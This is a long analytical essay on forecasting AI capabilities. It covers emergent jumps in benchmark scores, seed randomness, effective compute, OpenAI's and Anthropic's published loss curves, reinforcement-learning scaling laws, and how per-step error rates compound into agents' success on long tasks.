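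If the theory is roughly right, a forecaster could in principle calculate when a skill will appear. Suppose a model must see 1,000 examples to learn a certain unit. If the unit occurs once in ten million tokens, the model needs ten billion tokens of training text, and a unit ten times rarer would need 100 billion. But nobody has a list of the units or knows how often each one occurs, and a forecaster would need this information for the units that models haven't learned yet. A useful task may also require several units together, so a model couldn't do it until it had learned the rarest one.

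### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat score can also hide two opposite trends. Wu and Lo gathered results from 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by how badly the smaller models did on them. They scored a model on each question by the probability it gave the right option, divided by the total probability it gave all the options.

As models grew, they got worse and then better on the hardest questions, while on the easiest they got better, then worse, then better again. Below the threshold the two patterns roughly offset each other, so the overall score hardly moved. It began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easy questions started improving for the second time, because losses on one group no longer offset gains on the other.

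One of the hardest questions asks where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models gave 29% probability to an answer that would be right if the question had said "does", and only 18% to the correct one. A model that has learned some physics but gives too little weight to the word "doesn't" will do worse than one that guesses. With more training, it takes the negation into account and does better than guessing. The decline on easy questions is harder to explain. Wu and Lo compare it to a known pattern in which mid-sized networks fit noise in their training data and larger ones recover.

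### The luck of a training run

Training begins from random parameters and takes the data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Scaling studies usually train one model at each size, which assumes that the seed hardly matters. That assumption is good for average loss but can be wrong for individual skills.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The 200 models of each size differed only in their random seed. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly learned to add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a smooth measure,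 the loss on the worst token in each answer.

A researcher with one run per size could therefore see almost any pattern of successes and failures. If the chance of success at three successive sizes is 20%, 50% and 80%, there is about a one-in-three chance (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8) of two failures and then a success, which looks like a threshold at the third size.

To test language models without hundreds of full training runs, Zhao and colleagues took two finished Qwen2.5 models, replaced some of the weights at the top of each with random numbers, and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each model. When MMLU material made up a tenth of the text, the versions with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored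 around 25% or higher. The models near 0% had mostly failed to relearn how to answer in the required format, which is a modest skill. Still, the loss on MMLU answers split in the same way, while the ordinary training loss did not.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies what changes inside the model. The study used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each size trained from ten seeds. One task was to continue a repeated string of digits. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models tended to learn it earlier. In one run at the largest size, the probability of the correct digit stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 between two saved copies of the model that were 1,000 steps apart in a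 run of 143,000. Probability is a smooth measure, so the jump can't be due to the scoring method.

The change was in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it uses when predicting the next one. Just before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the string, but just after it, some focused on the previous digit and others on the digit to copy. When the researchers transplanted the later attention patterns into the earlier copy of the model, that copy immediately gained most of the skill. They found the same effect on three other simple tasks. Larger models have more heads, so they have more chances to learn a useful pattern early.

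*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, reports that all the Pythia runs of a given size ended with similar training losses but different skills. This seems to contradict Du's finding that models with equal losses perform equally well. The most likely explanation is that Du's group averaged over whole tests, on mostly larger models, while Baherwani's group looked at single prompts.

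Nobody knows how much the random seed still affects which skills the largest models learn, because nobody can afford to train one ten times. Both studies found that scale makes success more reliable, so the seed may hardly matter for most skills in models that large. For a skill close to its threshold, a sensible forecast would be a probability that the model will have it, even if the developer knows the training compute exactly.

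### Smooth is not the same as foreseeable

People debating emergence often conflate two claims: that the underlying change in the model is smooth, and that someone can predict the scale at which the change will matter. These claims are separate, because even an abrupt change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature.

Even when a skill improves smoothly, the date it becomes useful can be hard to predict. Suppose forecasters know that a model's error rate per token on a certain kind of program halves with every tenfold increase in compute, but they don't know whether a useful program needs 50 or 200 tokens to be exactly right. For an even chance of success, 50 tokens require an error rate of about 1.4% and 200 tokens require about 0.35%. That fourfold reduction takes 100 times the compute, or nearly three years of growth at five times a year, so their predicted date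 could be off by that long even though they know the whole curve.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a similar point in *Emergent abilities and grokking* with the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from almost zero to near certainty. Her coach can predict when this will happen because he can measure both her jump and the hurdle. Barak argues that when a task takes a lot of reasoning, people often can't break it into simpler, predictable parts until something has solved it.

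The original catalogue already contained evidence of this. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers for six of their BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models that scored at chance. The curve for each task was smooth, but they reported that it neither explained the jumps nor let them predict where the jumps would come. The computer scientist Tianshi Li raised the same objection to the *Mirage* paper, telling Quanta Magazine that it doesn't explain how to predict which measures will improve abruptly, or when.

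After a jump has happened, researchers can usually find some measure on which the curve looks smooth, but a forecaster has to choose the measure beforehand. OpenAI did so for GPT-4 when it extrapolated the logarithm of the pass rate on coding problems, and the forecast was good. However, the forecast covered only problems that small models could already solve occasionally, and OpenAI knew exactly what counted as a pass. A smooth trend is very useful when both conditions hold. They hold least often for the skills that people most want warning of, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, because small models never succeed and nobody has established how good a model would need to be.

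### Seeing a jump coming

Snell's group tried to locate a threshold using only models that had not yet reached it. They relied on fine-tuning, which here means training a finished model a little further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model rises above chance at a higher loss than an ordinary one, so the jump appears in weaker models. The more examples it trains on, the earlier the jump comes. The researchers fine-tuned models on many different amounts of data, found the threshold for each amount, and extrapolated back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt:

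score = A × max(T(D) − L, 0) + B

T(D) = k·(log D)^a + c

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, D is the number of examples, and T(D) is the loss at which the score begins to rise. The other letters are fitted constants.

They fitted the formula to partly trained copies of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an openly available model, and checked it on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They removed the most advanced copies and tried again to see how early the method would have worked.

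| Test | How far ahead the method worked, in compute | The same lead at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× | 11 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9× | 10 months |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3× | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× | 5 months |

The estimates of five to eleven months' warning are generous, because Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it missed the threshold by no more than 0.1 in loss. On the published Chinchilla curve, a change of 0.1 in loss near 5 × 10²² FLOP, where MMLU scores began to rise, corresponds to at least five times the compute. This conversion is rough because OpenLLaMA was trained on different text, and many of the forecasts missed by much less than 0.1. Still, a forecast could count as successful even if its error was larger than the lead it gave. On GSM8K, one forecast also failed between two that succeeded.

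The group made one prediction about a skill that no model in the series had. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, got 0.16% right. Using its method, the group estimated the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 billion to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction, because Meta trained its next very large model on different data.

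The researchers contrast their fourfold lead in compute with the thousandfold lead of OpenAI's coding forecast, which had the advantage of a trend already under way. The hints that van Adrichem and colleagues gave to small models rest on a similar idea, and have since been used to forecast a GSM8K score from models with a thousandth of the compute. Both methods need examples or worked solutions, so they can cover only skills that somebody has already written down. Fine-tuning may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills in one task.

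When small models succeed very rarely, a tester can give them more attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) introduces PassUntil, a method in which a model attempts the same problem until it has succeeded a set number of times, often once or twice. If r successes take K attempts, the estimated success rate is about r/K.

For example, suppose the negative logarithm of the success rate is 10 for a small model and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The success rates at four successive sizes are then 0.005%, 0.7%, 8% and 29%. If each model attempted 100 questions once, the first would almost certainly score zero and the second would score zero about half the time, so the skill would seem to start with the third. With enough attempts, a tester can measure the first two rates and extrapolate to the others. The smallest model would need about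 22,000 attempts per success on average.

Measuring a success rate takes more attempts as successes get rarer, and a computer has to be able to check the answers. Estimates from one or two successes are also rough, although this matters less when the rates differ by a factor of a hundred. A more basic problem is that the trend may not continue. If a model lacks some necessary component, like the attention patterns in Baherwani's runs, its occasional successes may be flukes, and their rate may not predict when the component will form.

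PassUntil also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where a model that knows nothing can guess the right answer a quarter of the time. For those, Wu and Lo suggest extending the trends for easy and hard questions separately, averaging the two, and converting the result into accuracy. Using only models below the threshold where accuracy starts to surge, they captured the surge well on the three sets of questions they tried. But they chose each threshold by eye from a chart that included the larger models. A forecaster working before the surge would not know whether the largest model available was just below the threshold or a hundredfold short of it.

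## Gains that pretraining compute does not count

A scaling law for loss applies to a fixed training method and covers only pretraining. But developers improve their methods and data between models, train each model further after pretraining, and let finished models use more compute on each answer. All of these can make a model more capable without adding to its pretraining compute. By 2025 their effect was so large that ranking the leading models' capabilities by pretraining compute alone would have put some in the wrong order.

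### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress means improvements in training methods and data that give the same result with less compute. Researchers usually express it as a multiplier. If developers in 2026 need only a quarter of the compute that they needed in 2023 to reach a given loss, their methods have gained a factor of four. Effective compute combines this gain with the compute itself:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency since a reference date

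A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would then count as 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 terms.

DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, for example, each took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, but Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 20 tokens per parameter could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

Other gains come from the optimizer, the procedure that decides how to adjust the parameters after each prediction. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, estimates that one recent optimizer, Muon, gives about a twofold gain on its own. It also describes gains from data. For instance, having a language model rephrase good texts on maths and general knowledge worked better than training on the originals several times. The comment also finds that some model families need more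 than ten times as much compute as others to reach the same score on HellaSwag, the test of sensible endings.

To estimate the overall rate, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used a scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year:

L = E + A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since the start of the data, and g and h are the rates at which parameters and tokens become more effective. The researchers found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty interval of 2 to 22 months.

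Over two years, that interval covers a huge range of gains. Halving every 22 months gives a 2.1-fold gain, halving every eight months gives an eightfold gain, and halving every two months gives a gain of about 4,100-fold. The last figure isn't believable, but the benchmark data was too noisy to exclude it. By comparison, a two-year forecast of the largest run's compute is uncertain by a factor of about three, so most of the error in a forecast of effective compute is likely to come from the efficiency term.

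Patel and Han's results suggest a slower rate. If their 12-fold gain from data and 3.7-fold gain from methods multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. However, they worked at a small scale and judged models by test scores, whereas the 2024 study used losses on standard texts. Multipliers also depend on scale, so neither figure necessarily holds for the largest models.

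The 2024 study concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, now thinks algorithms have become the main driver of progress, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his December post. His colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed at the same time that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them far less. The models below 10²⁶ FLOP included some that advanced the frontier.

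This is a problem for forecasts that assume the best model will come from the largest training run. The trend implied a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, but some of the best models of that year used less than a twenty-fifth as much. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run.

He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. A company's total research compute may therefore be a better guide to its future models than the size of its final training runs. Nobody has yet published a formula that predicts algorithmic progress from research compute nearly as accurately as scaling laws predict loss.

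### OpenAI's losses

A developer's losses depend on both its compute and its methods, so their change over time shows how fast its pretraining is improving overall. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 in 2026, but it barely changed for most of that period. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 in 2024, and Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2, at the end of 2025, was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4 was nearly three years earlier. GPT-4.5 was an exception, at 0.876. Losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November 2026.

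Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham, left out the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, which gave their rates of 0.022 and 0.156 a year. The second line is about seven times as steep as the first, but with only 13 models in the series, the ratio depends on how the lines are fitted. METR now puts the ratio at about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

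OpenAI had these losses before anyone else but could not use them to predict which skills would appear. Pachocki still doesn't know which skills to expect at 0.68 to 0.70.

The loss itself is easier to project, but only if the pace holds. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would release a model with a loss of 0.70 about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a loss of 0.761, and one with a loss of 0.68 about six months after Astra. At the earlier pace, reaching those losses would take about three and four years. A forecaster has to decide why the pace changed before choosing which pace to project forward.

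### Why the losses fell faster

AI may have begun to speed up AI research. The best outside evidence concerns Anthropic rather than OpenAI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the difference. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

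Earlier in 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Pachocki's expectations only partly support AI assistance as the explanation. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. It would be strange for him to expect that next year if he thought such a burst had already caused most of the fall in 2026.

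Another possibility is that improvements to pretraining built up before OpenAI used them. In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI put much of its effort into reasoning models and mostly released models whose pretraining was no better than GPT-4's. Meanwhile, researchers were presumably still finding better data and methods, and OpenAI's clusters were growing. When it trained new base models in 2026, several years of improvements could have appeared within months.

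A rough conversion into effective compute suggests that a backlog could be large enough. The conversion requires the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which OpenAI has not published, so it has to be guessed. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.15, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to about 7 times the compute if the irreducible loss is 0.3, about 20 times if it is 0.5, and about 80 times if it is 0.6. These figures are only indicative, because the exponent comes from different text. At fivefold annual growth, compute would have risen about 370-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, even without better methods. The fall in 2026 therefore looks more like OpenAI catching up with the long-run trend than leaping beyond it.

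If the backlog explains most of the fall, the losses should soon fall more slowly again. They fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. A forecaster who believed in a backlog would project roughly that rate, while one who believed in AI-assisted research would project the recent, faster rate or an even faster one.

The measurements could also be misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so a loss of 0.86 becomes about 0.905 even though the model predicts the text equally well. That increase would hide two years of improvement at the earlier pace. The tokenizer change could make the first line too flat, but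 it couldn't cause the drop two years later unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole curve's shape may be an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. A small sample makes every loss less certain, but OpenAI measured all the models on the same text, so much of the error should affect them equally. Critics also note that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code without necessarily making them better at anything else. This seems to matter little, at least among open models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the three were strongly correlated.

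A backlog, with some help from AI, is probably the best explanation for now. The data are not enough to tell the two explanations apart, because both predict a sudden fall in 2026, though they predict different results for 2027.

### Anthropic's losses

Anthropic answered OpenAI's disclosure with its own series, which provides a partial check. It measured loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two series are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, explains. The table gives some of the values that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts, but the date for Fable 5.2 is the date of Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). The capability score is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

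| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
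| Unreleased | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Whether Anthropic's losses fell faster in 2026 depends on which models one counts. They fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Claude Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026. From there to Fable 5.2, they fell by 0.022 a year, which is hardly any faster. If the series ends with the unreleased November model instead, the rate is 0.043 a year. That makes the recent slope look steeper than it is, because the earlier points are all released models, and Anthropic had an unreleased model with almost exactly Fable 5.2's loss about three months before it released Fable 5.2.

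According to METR, Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's losses were fairly flat beforehand while Anthropic's kept falling, which supports the idea of a backlog at OpenAI. From mid-2024 to November 2026, the loss of OpenAI's released models fell by 16% and that of Anthropic's by 15%. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the companies' floors may differ, but it is what one would expect if they made similar progress and released it on different schedules.

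### More capability at the same loss

Post-training can change what a model can do without changing the loss of its base model. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training lets the model use it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it to a task. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that has grown most. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

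OpenAI's models show how much this can add. Kaplan's post compares GPT-4o and o3, which score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the same models' scores on the original index.

| Model | Loss of base model | AECI | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

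o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index and about 18 points higher on Epoch's. For scale, Epoch scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch's interval for GPT-4o is wide, from 118 to 131, but well below o3's interval of 144 to 149. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is much less capable, so a forecaster who ranked the two by loss would have got the order wrong.

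Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.5 over eight months.

Even when loss and capability improve together, the same fall in loss can come with very different gains in capability. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Anthropic's unreleased models of August and November, the loss fell by 0.013 and the score rose by 10.5 points. The score rose about 2.4 points for each 0.001 fall in loss in the first case and 0.8 in the second, a difference too large for rounding to explain. To predict the next model's score, a forecaster who knew its loss exactly would still need to know how much post-training Anthropic planned to do.

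Ivanov has estimated how much of recent progress happens at a fixed loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, measured the losses of their base models, and fitted:

score = a − b × loss + c × release date

The last term is the gain over time among models with the same loss, which was 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

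All 19 models in Ivanov's estimate were already reasoning models, so it excludes the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models. OpenAI's scores rose by 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, at almost the same loss, which is more than three times Ivanov's rate. His figure is therefore closer to the pace of post-training once a method is established than to the gain from a new method. Newer models also tend to have lower losses, so with only 19 models it is hard to separate the effect of the date from that of the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

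### Longer reasoning

Developers can also use inference compute, which is the compute a model uses to answer. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the model makes a prediction without adjusting its parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP for a 100-token answer. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 100 times as much.

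Reinforcement learning makes this extra compute worth having. A model without it often gains little from a longer answer, but one trained on hard problems learns to check its work and try another approach. The compute can also go into separate attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.95ᵏ

This gives a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and over 99% in 100. Real attempts fail together more often than this calculation assumes, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it every time. Someone also has to pick out the successful attempt, which is easy for a computer-checked proof but hard for a business plan.

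As a result, a model now has a different capability score for each amount of inference compute. Epoch's labels can include the reasoning setting, as in "GPT-5.2 (xhigh)" for a model tested at a very high setting. Differences in test settings also affect comparisons between companies. For AECI, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public ones, so the 3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra, at 176.4, and Fable 5.2, at 179.4, is only weak evidence that Fable 5.2 is more capable.

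OpenAI's losses fell suddenly in 2026. If better pretraining makes models more capable, capability should have risen suddenly too, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's Capability Index shows a break at that time. Longer reasoning may also explain this. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models differ both in how well their base models predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. OpenAI's progress could have come mainly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and more from better text prediction in 2026. Models can use many tokens on both indices, so the indices could have risen steadily throughout.

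METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports. It fits the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 well. It also requires gains in token use to have slowed in 2026 just as pretraining sped up, because otherwise the indices would have risen faster. Scoring the same models when they have to answer immediately could test the hypothesis. OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, which is consistent with it.

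### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has scaling laws of its own, but they cover a much shorter range. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how a model's pass rate grows during this stage. They fitted an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning starts, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, M is 10,000 chip-hours and B is 1. The pass rate is then 40% at 10,000 chip-hours, 53% at 50,000 and 56% at 100,000, and doubling the compute to 200,000 adds less than two percentage points.

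The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it correctly predicted the pass rate at 100,000. For a larger model, they used the first 16,000 chip-hours to predict the pass rate at 45,000. They found that some changes to the training recipe raise the ceiling, while many others only help the model approach it sooner. A developer can therefore use short runs to reject a recipe that starts well but levels off early.

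These forecasts extrapolate to two or three times the compute they were fitted to, compared with 300 times for Delphi's loss and at least 10,000 times for GPT-4's. They also predict only the pass rate of one base model, trained with one recipe, on problems like those it practised on. They don't predict whether practice at maths will make the model better at contract law, or what the same recipe would do for a base model that nobody has trained yet. The run of 100,000 chip-hours used about 10²³ FLOP, by the round figures given earlier for a chip's speed. If Grok 4's reinforcement learning used nearly as much compute as its pretraining, it was more than a thousand times larger than that run.

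Progress from reinforcement learning may be less regular than progress from pretraining, where every token gives the model something to learn from. With a simple right-or-wrong reward, an attempt of 10,000 tokens supplies at most one bit of information, and if the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. How quickly the model improves therefore depends on whether its developer can find problems that it solves sometimes but not always. The supply of such problems depends on people's choices and changes with each new model.

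Some forecasters have tried to predict when the boost from reinforcement learning will run out. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that recent progress sped up because reinforcement learning was catching up with the scale of pretraining, which could happen only once. If the speedup ended soon, it would have moved the longer trend forward by less than a year in total. *METR time horizons now 10x year* similarly predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of developers' compute. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. It was then growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

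The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when METR estimated that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models made a one-off jump and also improved two to three times as fast as other models. A single catch-up explains the jump more easily than it explains the faster trend.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that the speed-up may still have been a one-off change, but one that each company went through at a different time. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, perhaps because that was when large-scale reinforcement learning began to work for each company. The overall frontier may have kept advancing quickly because Anthropic took the lead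 as its own speed-up began. On this view, AI-assisted research need not have caused Anthropic's acceleration. The explanation cannot account for the fall in OpenAI's base-model losses, though, because reinforcement learning doesn't affect them. If better pretraining has taken over from reinforcement learning as the main source of OpenAI's gains, the earlier forecasts may have been right that one boost would fade but wrong to assume that nothing would replace it.

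## From test scores to usefulness

A model can improve steadily but stay useless for a given job for years, then become worth using within a few months. Most jobs take many steps, so a small gain in the reliability of each step produces a large gain in the number of jobs the model finishes. People also have no reason to use a model until it saves them more time than they lose to its mistakes, and gradual improvement can be enough to reach that point.

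### How errors compound

An AI agent is a model that does a task by taking one action after another, such as opening a file, changing a line and running the program. Suppose a repair takes 100 actions and a mistake in any of them spoils it. If each action succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the repair succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰. As p rises from 98% to 99% to 99.9%, the repair's chance of success rises from 13% to 37% to 90%, while the score on a benchmark of single actions would rise by less than two points. The same arithmetic, applied to the tokens of an answer, explained some of the jumps in test scores.

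Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to s:

H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time has an even chance of finishing a job of about 34 steps. At 99% the length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, however small the error rate already is.

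The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, whatever happened before it, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents repair some. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and fixes four out of five of those mistakes, only 0.2% of its steps leave an unrepaired mistake, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. Most agents repair a smaller share than that. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which used AI models as judges, 69.5% of the runs that contained a mistake never recovered to solve the task. In 38.5%, the agent never flagged the error in its reasoning.

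Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in one coding system, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that gap is probably because some edits are harder than others.

In a cleaner test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list that paired five-letter words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when the models answered without written reasoning, even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to include a chosen share of errors. The more errors a model's history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, and making the model larger didn't help.

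Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 steps in one go, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. If those are the lengths at which they succeed half the time, their per-step accuracies are 99.97% and 99.84%, a difference few benchmarks could detect.

Because agents break both assumptions, the formula can be wrong in either direction. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33% on tasks four times as long, but the model succeeded on only 22.2%. The average over all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, whereas the formula applied to that average predicts 34%. The paper attributes Qwen's shortfall to clustered errors. But clustering alone would leave more runs free of errors than the formula predicts, so Qwen's steps must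 also have become less reliable on the longer tasks.

### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured a task by the time a person needs for it instead of counting steps. He proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute of that time, which gives:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Under this model, an agent that can do a day's work may not manage two days' work, because it has to get through both days without failing.

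Ord based this on METR's results for 170 software and reasoning tasks, where his curve fitted about as well as METR's own, which has one more adjustable parameter. He offered it as a rough regularity and said nobody knew whether it would hold for other tasks. The formula suits work in which every part has to be right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies it to a set of mathematical puzzles, but notes that many of them depend on a single correct insight.

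Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. With a κ of 0.6 and a half-life of one hour, an agent succeeds on 84% of six-minute tasks and 9% of eight-hour tasks. Ord's model gives 93% and 0.4% for the same half-life.

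Ord accepted the correction within weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he also warned that Hamilton's and METR's curves fit the data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 on the task length at which an agent is 99% reliable.

They may both have read too much into the curve. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like this can't show whether the failure rate falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks of each length are easy and half are hard, it succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The 41% is well above the 25% that Ord's model predicts, even though the agent's failure rate stays constant within each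 task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

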